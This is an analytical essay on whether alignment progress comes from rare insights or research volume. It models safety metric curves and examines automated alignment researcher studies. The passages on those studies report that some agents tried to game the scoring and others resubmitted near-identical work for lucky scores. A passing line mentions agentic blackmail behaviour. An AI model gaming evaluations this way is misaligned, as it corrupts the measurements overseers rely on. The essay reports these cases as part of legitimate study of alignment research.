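# What genius-insight and volume-driven models of alignment research predict for safety metric curves

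## What are the two models of alignment progress, and what is a safety metric curve?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Their work ranges from training chatbots to refuse to help with crimes to developing mathematical theories of what it means for a machine to have a goal. They disagree about how the field advances. In the genius-insight model, most alignment progress comes from a few large ideas that ordinary research labour, human or automated, rarely produces. In the volume-driven model, progress depends mainly on the total amount of competent research done.

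The disagreement matters in practice because AI companies have begun to hand alignment research to AI. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and refines alignment experiments by itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an AAR at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. A company can make a lot of progress by running thousands of AARs if volume drives progress, but they may add little if progress depends on rare insight.

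Safety measurements are one way to tell the models apart. Rare ideas should produce occasional sudden improvements, each traceable to a named idea, while volume should produce steady improvement in step with the amount of work done. Whether real measurements can distinguish the models depends on how the two models are defined and exactly what is plotted.

### The genius-insight model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated this view bluntly in point 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that paying $5 million each to a group of people with brilliant records in other fields would not produce great alignment work. He reasoned that these people succeeded where results quickly prove good or bad, and might not do equally great work without that feedback. They also chose a field where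 their genius would be easy to see, which may not be the field that most needed it. And they probably lack whatever ability alignment demands, because it is rare.

This is a stronger claim than "alignment needs geniuses", since it means that even proven geniuses will mostly fall short. Two points earlier in the list, Yudkowsky says that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, and that another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". Someone who believes that has little reason to trust a safety metric either. He concedes that highly talented people, especially young ones who are interested and have done their reading, are more likely to make a core contribution than a random person.

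Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how long research takes. He has written that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that several of them together do not finish a line of work correspondingly sooner. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives a toy calculation. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 form four chunks that each take 25 years no matter how many people work on them, so the whole job takes at least 25 years.

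Soares thinks that, as a rule of thumb, many people can easily divide up the work of observing how current systems behave, but not work that needs a good theoretical framework. In the worst case, a new generation has to grow up with the half-finished framework before anyone can see past it. The research institute Epoch AI makes the general economic point in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams who write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge, so extra researchers help only as far as the work divides into different useful tasks.

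Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, adds the claim that progress arrives as nameable ideas, which doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's point about rare minds or Soares's about serial years. Ngo holds that hard scientific problems usually require compelling insights, meaning ideas that listeners readily see would be big if true, even if they don't accept that the ideas solve the problem. Relativity and natural selection are examples. Ngo reviewed the candidate insights then on offer in alignment, such as splitting a complex task into parts that humans can supervise more easily, and judged none of them sufficient for the hard version of the problem. He also listed cases from the history of science that fit his view less well, such as quantisation, which first looked like a hack to make the equations work. A critic added that insights tend to look clean in hindsight. Ngo replied that the big ideas he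 had in mind needed further work before they became mature theories, decades of it in Darwin's case, which would make such ideas hard to date on a chart.

Recent mathematics is some evidence against the "or automated" half of the model. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts. How much of this was new thinking is a separate question. An OpenAI model had earlier proved a weaker version, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, found in that proof many things people "had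 toyed with" but never put together. Either way, AI can now do what most mathematicians thought only a rare mind could. But mathematics is close to the ideal case of a field with quick feedback, because a computer can check a proof, and point 40 is a warning about track records in such fields.

### The volume-driven model

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, describe their AAR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* as a system that "turns compute into alignment progress". They start from the premise that human researchers are the bottleneck, because the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. In principle, they write, thousands of AARs in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. They also discuss research taste, the ability to pick the right thing to try next. If taste is judged only by final results, they think it debatable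 whether research needs it or just a diversity of attempts. This directly challenges the genius-insight model, which attributes progress to rare people with roughly that ability.

Jan Leike, one of their co-authors, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his most important lesson from experience with Anthropic's commercial models is that simple interventions work very well. To stop models from taking harmful actions such as blackmail when they act as agents, his colleagues made some example data, training prompts and data for the reward model, and the measured behaviour fell to essentially zero. He adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those decisions could still account for much of the research's value, as the other side claims.

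In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, asks for ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and instruction-following over many rounds of experiment. He rejects the view that alignment is only missing "one clever idea", and says his own research goal is to make the "alignment line" steeper.

These positions reflect a deeper dispute about how research fields are built. *So you want to make marginal progress* (Wentworth, 2025) compares a field to friends planning a long drive. One of them works out the main route while the others work on smaller problems, such as where to buy petrol. A petrol station is no use if the route goes elsewhere, so most work on subproblems is wasted unless it would help on nearly any route.

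Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that many fields have no central problem of this kind. His main example is making AI more capable. Better training data, better architectures and better optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) come from largely separate efforts, and their gains multiply. He thinks medicine and computer chess are similar. Wentworth answered that in such fields somebody has already solved the big problem and only the small pieces remain. Greenblatt granted that an earlier change of paradigm may have been necessary, but pointed out that most productive work still happens on the small pieces, and that many people in deep learning did not notice when the big problem had been solved.

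The two views are closer than they sound. When another commenter imagined being 65% sure of the main route, Wentworth agreed that working on that assumption was fine. He thinks the hard case is a field where nobody knows what the routes are. The main question is therefore whether alignment researchers have found their route yet, and the volume-driven model is much more plausible if they have.

### Which kind of research each model fits

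In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts alignment research by how people can tell whether it is good. Some work aims to improve a clear metric, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In empirical alignment research more broadly, researchers form hypotheses, test them on real models and revise them, much as in other experimental sciences. One of his examples is an experiment in which training a model on insecure computer code made it misaligned in other ways. Conceptual alignment research has to be judged by thinking and arguing alone, because no experiment or formal proof is available when the judgement is made. His examples are attempts to define agency, early proposals for supervising AI through debate, and overall safety strategies.

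The volume-driven model fits empirical research best, because many workers can divide up the experiments and a failed attempt wastes little effort when the failure is visible. The genius-insight model fits conceptual research, where more attempts mostly produce more arguments that nobody can settle. The match is imperfect because Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be checked, not by the talent needed to produce it. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because experiments and mathematics could test it. Rare insights can also occur in empirical alignment research, where they could change a safety metric.

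Carlsmith's view draws on both models. He assumes that safe superintelligence will require a good deal more conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that AI able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts mainly requires much more empirical work of the current kind, without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

Few people hold either model in pure form. Wen and colleagues want to automate well-specified problems so that humans have more time for vaguer and riskier bets. Leike still says that aligning systems too capable for humans to follow is an unsolved problem. On the other side, nine tenths of the labour in Soares's toy calculation can be split among however many people are available, and a commenter on his essay says that once someone has invented the framework, an enormous amount of engineering talent can work on it in parallel.

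### What goes on the chart

A safety metric is a repeatable numerical measure of how safely a model behaves. A common one is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers therefore measure proxies, and then have to judge how much the proxies reveal. The metrics also fall almost entirely on the empirical side of Carlsmith's division, where the volume-driven model fits best, so a chart of them could look smooth even if the conceptual problems saw no progress.

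A safety metric curve plots a safety metric against either calendar time or research effort, measured in researcher-hours, agent-hours, experiments run or money spent. The choice of horizontal axis matters a great deal. In an invented example, a company releases six models at six-month intervals, and a tester runs the same 500 attacks against each, where a lower attack success rate is better.

| Release | Months since first release | Researcher-hours since first release | Attack success rate | Average of all releases so far |
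|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 6 | 10,000 | 56% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 20,000 | 52% | 56% |
| 4 | 18 | 100,000 | 20% | 47% |
| 5 | 24 | 110,000 | 16% | 41% |
| 6 | 30 | 120,000 | 12% | 36% |

Plotted over time, the attack success rate falls by 4 points per release, drops by 32 points at the fourth release, and then falls slowly again. The 32-point drop is a step change, meaning an improvement between neighbouring data points that is much larger than the earlier trend and noise would produce. With 500 attacks per model, the difference between two releases has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance might explain one of the small declines but not the large one.

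Against effort, the same six numbers lie on a straight line. The rate falls by 4 points for every 10,000 researcher-hours, all the way down, and the fourth release stands out only because the company put 80,000 hours into it. Anyone who saw just the dates would go looking for a breakthrough. (Effort figures are also much harder to come by than release dates.)

The last column separates the frontier from the field average. The frontier is the best system at a given date, which here is always the newest release. The field average is the mean over all systems in use. If customers keep using every old model equally, the average falls by only 9 points when the fourth release arrives, and then by 5 or 6 points with each later release.

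A chart may also show every result or only the best one so far. The second kind, a best-so-far curve, can only stay level or improve. If a seventh release scored 18%, a chart of every result would show the setback, while the best-so-far curve would stay at 12%. Chen and colleagues plot both for their AARs, with a point for each method tried and a line for the best valid method to date. They warn that the line's final height is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

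The people quoted above argue about talent, time and the structure of fields, but they seldom say what these charts should look like. Barak mentions a slope, but he drew his graphs from intuition and called them fake in the title. Most of the predictions about curves are therefore inferences from the models, and people who hold those models might not accept all of them.

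## What curve does each model predict?

The predicted curves are easiest to work out for one metric on one problem, such as the attack success rate of a company's chatbots. In that case, a short formula is enough for each model.

### Volume: error falls as a power of effort

For the volume-driven model, economists have a ready-made formula, which they use to describe how costs fall as manufacturers gain experience:

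error = e0 × E^(−b)

E is the total work done so far, as a multiple of the work done by the first measurement. The error at that first measurement is e0, and b sets how fast the error falls as work accumulates. Suppose the error is an attack success rate that starts at 40%, and b is 0.5. Quadrupling the total work then halves the rate, because 4^(−0.5) is one half. The rate is 20% at E = 4, 10% at E = 16 and 5% at E = 64. Each halving takes three times as much new work as all the work done before it.

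Curves of this form are called power laws. They have been used in manufacturing since a 1936 study of aircraft production costs. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value of b, which means costs fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles.

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, showed that random search is enough to produce such a curve. In the simplest case, an engineer tries designs at random and keeps the cheapest so far. Each new design is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. If the best design costs c, the next attempt beats it with probability c, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. Each success therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. The expected cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it is 0.1 after 9 attempts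 and 0.01 after 99. For large t this is a power law with b = 1.

If the designs are training recipes and the cost is the attack success rate, this is the purest volume-driven model, because no attempt is cleverer than any other. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than blind search. They also extend the model to designs whose parts affect each other. If every change affects d parts at once, b becomes 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard a single part is to improve. Safety training that also makes a chatbot less helpful is one such interaction, and it would slow the decline without changing its general form.

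*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) models the growth rate of a technology as α × A^(−β) × S, where A is the technology's level, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a safety metric, A could be 1/error, the average number of attempts an attacker needs for one success. Adding up the growth over time then gives a power law in cumulative effort, with b = 1/β.

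Their estimates of β are 0.2 for the density of computer chips, 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and as high as 7.2 for corn yields. If safety research behaved like chip density, doubling cumulative effort would cut the error by 97%. The cut would be 18% if it behaved like the whole economy and 9% if it behaved like corn yields. In the corn case, halving the error would take about 150 times the effort. Someone can therefore accept the volume-driven model and still think that no feasible amount of work will be enough.

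Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title because it treats exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more density than the first. The choice of scale also matters for a safety metric. On an ordinary chart, a fall from 40% to 20% looks steep and a fall from 2% to 1% barely shows, although each doubles the attacker's work. On a logarithmic scale, the two falls look equally large. Anyone looking for steps in a chart should therefore choose the scale first.

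### The same law plotted against time

Most charts plot the metric against time, so the curve also depends on how quickly effort accumulates. The table below uses e0 = 40% and b = 0.5 for three invented fields. With constant effort, researchers do the same amount of work every year. With growing effort, the cumulative total doubles every year. With interrupted effort, researchers work at the constant rate but stop during years 3 and 4.

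| Year | Constant effort | Growing effort | Interrupted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 23% | 20% | 28% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| 5 | 18% | 10% | 23% |
| 6 | 16% | 7% | 20% |

Constant effort produces a curve that flattens, as it would if the field were running out of ideas. Growing effort removes 29% of the remaining error every year, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Interrupted effort produces a plateau and then a sudden fall of 5 points, which could be mistaken for the result of a breakthrough.

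If the volume-driven model is right, steady exponential progress is therefore a sign that effort is growing. Bloom and colleagues found that chip density grew by a steady 35% a year for nearly half a century while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. For the US economy, they estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. If companies stopped expanding their alignment teams, the volume-driven model would predict a flatter curve, so seeing one would not be evidence against the model. Muth's theory also predicts late flattening, because a fixed stock of possibilities eventually has nothing better left in it.

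Exponential growth in effort also makes the cause of progress hard to identify. If cumulative effort and error both follow exponential trends over time, then error is a power function of cumulative effort, whether or not the effort caused the improvement. Economists call this Sahal's identity. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that it holds well in historical data, where elapsed time and cumulative production explain falling costs about equally well. A smooth decline in error in a growing field therefore fits the volume-driven model, but it fits equally well if progress happens over time regardless of how many people work on it. Telling these explanations apart requires a period in which effort sped up, slowed down or stopped.

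Real curves are also rougher than those in the table. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled progress in 53 technologies as random walks with drift. In such a model, each year's change is an average improvement plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so one lucky year shifts the whole later curve. Small jumps and short stalls are therefore normal even when the underlying rate of progress is steady.

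### Insight: a jump process

In the genius-insight model, the error stays level until somebody has a big idea, and then it drops. Mathematicians call this a jump process. In its simplest version, jumps arrive at an average rate of r per year and are equally likely at every moment. The probability that t years pass without one is e^(−rt).

If r is 0.5, or one big idea every two years on average, the probability of no jump in a four-year period chosen in advance is e^(−2), or 13.5%. Over 20 years, the probability of at least one gap that long is about 82%. A long flat stretch is therefore normal under this model and is little evidence against it. It also doesn't make a jump overdue, since the probability of one in the following year is 39% however long the wait has been.

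A flat stretch counts against the volume-driven model if it comes early in a field's life and people kept working through it. In the table above, constant effort halves the error between years 1 and 4. A later flat stretch is weaker evidence, because the same formula lowers the error only from 10% to 8.9% between years 16 and 20, and a test with 500 attacks could easily miss a change that small.

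A short record also provides little evidence about r. The probability of exactly one jump in four years is about 27% whether big ideas come every two years or every ten years on average, so such a record barely helps distinguish between those rates.

The sizes of the jumps can also be compared, for example in halvings. A fall from 40% to 20% is one halving, and a fall from 40% to 2.5% is four. The genius-insight model suggests a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most ideas produce a fraction of a halving and a rare one produces several.

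A common way of counting jumps can miss a process like this. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so it is 95 years ahead of schedule. But if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the method records no discontinuity. Suppose that past insights have halved an error every two years on average. If the error then stays flat for four years, an idea that cuts it to a quarter only brings it back to trend, so the method records no discontinuity even though the chart shows an obvious step.

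### Two questions, four combinations

The slogans "genius" and "volume" each combine two claims. The first is about whether progress consists of a few large contributions or many small ones, and the second is about whether contributions arrive faster when more people, or more AARs, do ordinary competent work. Either position on the first is compatible with either position on the second, which gives four combinations.

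| | Ordinary effort raises the arrival rate | Ordinary effort does not raise the arrival rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Few, large contributions** | Steps that come closer together in time when effort grows | Steps at random dates, no closer together when effort grows |
| **Many, small contributions** | A smooth decline that steepens when effort grows | A smooth decline whose pace hiring does not change |

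The pure genius-insight model is at the top right and the pure volume-driven model is at the bottom left. The bottom right would describe research in which every small result depends on the one before, like the long serial chunks in Soares's toy calculation. Progress there would be smooth, but a company could not get more of it by spending more money.

The top-left case is the hardest to identify from a chart. Suppose one experiment in every 1,000 produces an idea that halves the error, and nobody can predict which one. A field that runs 500 experiments a year gets such an idea every two years on average. Its chart is the same staircase as in the jump process above, with a 13.5% chance of four flat years. At 5,000 experiments a year, the field gets five such ideas a year, and the chance of even four flat months is only 19%. Every step has a date and probably a name attached to it, but volume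 drives the whole curve, and nobody in the field needs rare ability.

McNerney and colleagues found a less obvious way to produce the same staircase. In one of their simulations, one part of a seven-part design is much harder to improve than the others because changing it disturbs several parts at once. The other parts get cheaper until this one makes up most of the total cost. It rarely improves, but when it does, the total cost can drop sharply. In another simulation, four parts are equally hard to improve, so their separate jumps average out and the cost falls steadily. Both simulations use the same blind trial and error, so a staircase can result from the structure of a problem rather than the talent of the people working on it. Record statistics, the mathematics of the best result among many trials, also produce steps, but for another reason.

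Whether adding researchers brings large ideas sooner depends partly on how much the time needed for each idea varies. Suppose ten researchers each pursue a different approach that would eventually work. If every approach takes exactly 30 years, the first success comes after 30 years, just as it would with one researcher. But if the time varies, with the same chance of success every year and an average of 30 years, the expected wait for the first success is three years. Extra people therefore speed up unpredictable research far more than research with a long fixed minimum. Yudkowsky's view adds the condition that extra people shorten the wait only if they have some chance of finding the idea at all.

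### Predictions beyond the shape of the curve

Whether a curve is smooth or a staircase is evidence about the rows of the table above, but it provides almost no evidence about the columns, which are mainly what companies that plan to run thousands of AARs need to know about. The two pure models also differ in four other ways.

| Observation | Genius-insight model | Volume-driven model |
|---|---|---|
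| Ordinary staff doubles | No change in the pace of progress | A steeper decline |
| Period after a jump | A plateau until the next big idea | A return to the earlier slope |
| Cause of a large improvement | One idea that people can name | Many pieces of work, none decisive |
| Share of total progress from the top few contributions | Most of it | Little of it |

**Doubling the staff.** This prediction is in principle the strongest of the four, because only it directly concerns the effect of effort. But a doubling is too small to show up in a typical metric. Suppose a field has reached an error of 10% after ten years of constant effort. With b = 0.5, two more years at the old staffing bring the error to 9.1%, while two years with double the staff bring it to 8.5%. If progress instead comes in large jumps whose rate rises with effort, chance can hide the difference. Suppose two fields can each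 expect two jumps in four years, and one doubles its staff so that it can expect four. There is still a 27% chance that the larger field gets no more jumps than the smaller.

Much larger changes in effort would be more informative. Raising cumulative effort 16-fold should cut an error of 10% to 2.5% if b is 0.5, and the low cost of AARs makes an increase on that scale conceivable. A disappointing result could still mean either that ordinary effort doesn't help or that the AARs duplicated each other's work. Bloom and colleagues discuss an adjustment for duplication in which the output of ideas rises with S^λ. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 1.7 times as many ideas. They expect duplication to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, and switching on thousands of AARs together would be an extreme case of sudden growth.

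Success may also lead to more effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that semiconductor research grew so fast because demand for better chips made it worth paying for. Similarly, a company might hire more safety researchers after a breakthrough makes it clear what to work on. Progress and effort would then rise together even if the breakthrough caused both. The best test is an increase in effort with an unrelated cause, such as a large donation or a fall in the price of computing.

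History is a poor guide to what follows a jump, because progress sped up after some jumps and stalled after others. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of 38 technological trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. In 1987, the discovery of the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record temperature for conducting without resistance by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. But after the Egyptians built their tallest pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

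A faster slope after a jump fits neither pure model well. It suggests that one idea opened up a new area and ordinary work then exploited it, which is roughly what Greenblatt conceded about paradigm changes. A plateau after a jump is somewhat better evidence for the genius-insight model, but only if effort continued and the metric still had room to improve. The slope after a jump is still a weak test of that model, because people who hold it can accept both outcomes.

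Tracing a step in the curve to a named idea is weak evidence that an insight caused it, because people name methods whether or not those methods matter much. A large improvement may also have a famous cause that wasn't an insight. The Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about 1 mile. Grace suspects that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but wasn't worth building, since it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. A chatbot company could produce a similar step in its attack success rate if it were willing to have the model refuse far more harmless requests.

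Other cases fit both models. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives had reached about twice its power. Nuclear weapons depended on both newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace leaves open whether discontinuities come more from insights or from "turning known cranks of progress".

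The prediction becomes stronger with an ablation, which removes one component and measures how much of the result is lost. If a company's attack success rate fell from 40% to 10% but returns to 38% without the new idea, the idea was necessary for almost all of the improvement. That doesn't show that finding it took genius, because the lucky experiment in the top left of the four-way table would pass the same test.

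**Concentration of progress** is the best guide to whether contributions are large or small. It doesn't depend on dates, so it still works when slow adoption of a big idea produces a gradual curve. If contribution sizes follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, the largest tenth make up 46% of the total, compared with 10% if all contributions were equally large.

Historical evidence on concentration is mixed. AI Impacts found that large, clear discontinuities accounted for 14% of progress on average across its 38 trends, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. Those figures are probably high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even so, some well-known advances in AI did not count as discontinuities. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, had an error rate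 less than ten years ahead of the previous trend. Chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computing power better algorithms saved. It estimates that the transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that became the standard for language models, gave the same benefit as about a sevenfold increase in computing power, with a plausible range from 3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, this was about a fifth of all the gains from algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of typical progress.

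A fifth is a large share for one idea, but the other four fifths came from elsewhere. The estimate may be too low if the transformer also let researchers make productive use of much more computing power. Ho and colleagues also warn that their method can't reliably measure the contribution of individual innovations and that experiments would do it better. For alignment, the equivalent experiment would be to remove each safety technique from a finished model in turn and compare how much safety declines each time, although the shares would be hard to add up if techniques overlap or depend on each other.

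## Can sheer volume of trials produce steps?

A research team can produce steps in a metric curve without anyone having an unusually good idea. If its members try many equally promising things and keep the best result, their best-so-far curve stays flat most of the time and occasionally jumps. Simple probability gives the expected number of jumps. Two 2026 studies of AARs provide real curves to compare with that number, because the researchers know how much work went into them.

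### Records among equally promising attempts

Suppose a team tests 150 training methods, none more promising than any other. The first score is a record by default, and the second is a record half the time. The tenth is a record only if it is the best of the first ten. Each of those ten is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is one in ten. In general, attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n, and the expected number of records after n attempts is

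1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

This sum is close to ln(n) + 0.58 for large n, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives, so it grows very slowly.

| Attempts so far | Expected records | Chance that the next attempt is a record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 9% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 150 | 5.6 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.1% |

More than half of the records in a run of 150 attempts come in the first ten. After that, the flat stretches between records lengthen. A team has to about double its total number of attempts to have an even chance of another record. The average wait is infinite, as *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes, because a lucky early score can stand for an enormous number of attempts.

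On a finished chart of 150 attempts, the best one is equally likely to fall anywhere, so on average it comes around attempt 75. The record before it comes around attempt 38 on average, and the one before that around attempt 19. According to *Records in a changing world*, this pattern is only useful in hindsight. A team can estimate from its latest record when the previous one came, but it can't forecast the next one in the same way.

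The flat stretches need not get longer in calendar time. If a field doubles its total number of attempts every year, it averages about 0.69 records a year, and the chance of a year without a record stays at 50%. Blind search with exponentially growing effort therefore produces jumps with the same timing as the genius-insight model's jump process.

How often new records occur doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, as *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) explains for weather records, but the distribution does affect the height of the steps. In Muth's simplest case, each record halves the remaining cost on average. If scores follow an exponential distribution, each record adds the same amount on average. With a Pareto distribution of exponent 1.5, each record is on average three times the previous one, so blind search can also produce a huge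 late step.

The number of records also varies a lot by chance. For 150 attempts, the variance formula in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) gives a standard deviation of about 2, so anything from two to nine records would be unremarkable.

Real researchers learn from their results, which should make later attempts better and records more frequent. In an extreme case, each attempt starts from the previous one and its score moves up or down at random. This random walk produces about 14 records in 150 attempts, compared with 5.6 under the 1/n rule. A count far above 5.6 therefore suggests that attempts build on each other. But a team that starts with the best published method may set fewer records than the rule predicts, because its first score is already hard to beat.

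Noise in the scoring is enough to produce records. An agent that submits the same method 150 times to a noisy judge should also expect 5.6 of them. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, runs teams of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time, and each run produces a couple of hundred submissions. Its paper *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports a "steady staircase of improvement" in one run. It also reports that agents in several runs resubmitted near-identical work in the hope of a lucky score, which would look the same as a discovery on a best-so-far chart.

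### Systems that need every part

Steps also appear if a system works only when every part is in place. Suppose a chatbot has ten weaknesses and an attacker always tries all ten. If engineers fix one a month through ordinary work, the attack success rate stays at 100% for nine months and falls to zero in the tenth. The last fix may have been no harder than the others, but whoever made it could easily get the credit for a breakthrough.

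A milder version of the same effect occurs when parts are merely unreliable. If a safeguard needs ten independent components to work and each works 80% of the time, the safeguard works 11% of the time. Raising each component to 90% brings the total to 35%, and raising each to 99% brings it to 90%. Steady progress on the components therefore improves the safeguard little at first and then seems to improve it suddenly.

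Researchers can build this effect into a metric through how they calculate it. Chen and colleagues measure each training method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculate the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes. They report the geometric mean of these fractions as the share of "safety headroom" closed. This mean is zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve.

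Chen and colleagues had good reason to use the geometric mean, since it rewards methods that improve every benchmark, but it can turn a modest improvement into a large step. Suppose a method closes 60% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth. Its overall score is 0%. If a small change then closes 10% of the gap on the fourth benchmark, the overall score jumps to 38%. With an arithmetic mean, it would have risen only from 45% to 47.5%.

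They changed the formula for a later experiment that covered ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The untrained models already did well on most of the ten, so a method would often have failed to improve at least one, which would have reduced its whole score to zero. The new formula takes the geometric mean over the kinds that improved and multiplies it by the fraction that improved. A method that closes half the gap on nine of the ten and makes no progress on the tenth scores 45% under this formula and 0% under the original.

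Separate scores for the parts can usually show what caused a jump. Most parts will have improved before the jump if ordinary work gradually put them in place, but they will have improved at the same time if one idea fixed them all.

### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues gave nine AARs, each running on Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong AI model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who will have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. In the main task, a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

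Success is measurable because the researchers have the correct answers and can hide them from the AARs. Their metric is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on the correct answers. The PGR is 0.75 if the weak model gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method reaches 75%. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model.

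Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AARs reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including computing. Wen and colleagues plot PGR against cumulative research hours, with a line for each AAR and a bold line for the best result so far.

If the humans worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the AARs' total. The AARs also started with the humans' code for the published methods. They could submit unlimited answers for scoring, so 0.97 is the best of many tries on the same test and is probably somewhat too high. Some AARs tried to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

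Several of the AARs' methods have a name and a date and would look like insights on a chart, although a team of identical agents found them all by trial and error. Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples. Wen and colleagues describe it as "alien" and say that the AARs succeeded in many directions where they themselves had expected failure. Another method reached a PGR of 0.93 by combining a search for a "truth direction" inside the strong model with a form of random search over its parameters.

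Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) cautiously suggests that AARs could find by brute force the ideas that a researcher with excellent taste would have thought of.

But the AARs had some human help. The researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting direction of a few words, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing the weight of different training examples. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly training a model on its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and finished at almost three times the human PGR, instead of more than four times.

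Supporters of the genius-insight model can attribute this result to the taste required to choose the directions, while supporters of the volume-driven model can say the directions worked by preventing duplication. The directions were vague, which favours the second explanation. Wen and colleagues also tried giving the agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, but this worked much worse. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. A fixed research workflow also did worse than none. Both findings come from preliminary runs.

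The methods transferred unevenly to other problems. Anthropic reports that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the AARs' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects for it. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, below the top score. On Sonnet 4, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, and they tested only this idea. Still, a plot of the safety of Anthropic's products would have shown no step from research that raised the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97.

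### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

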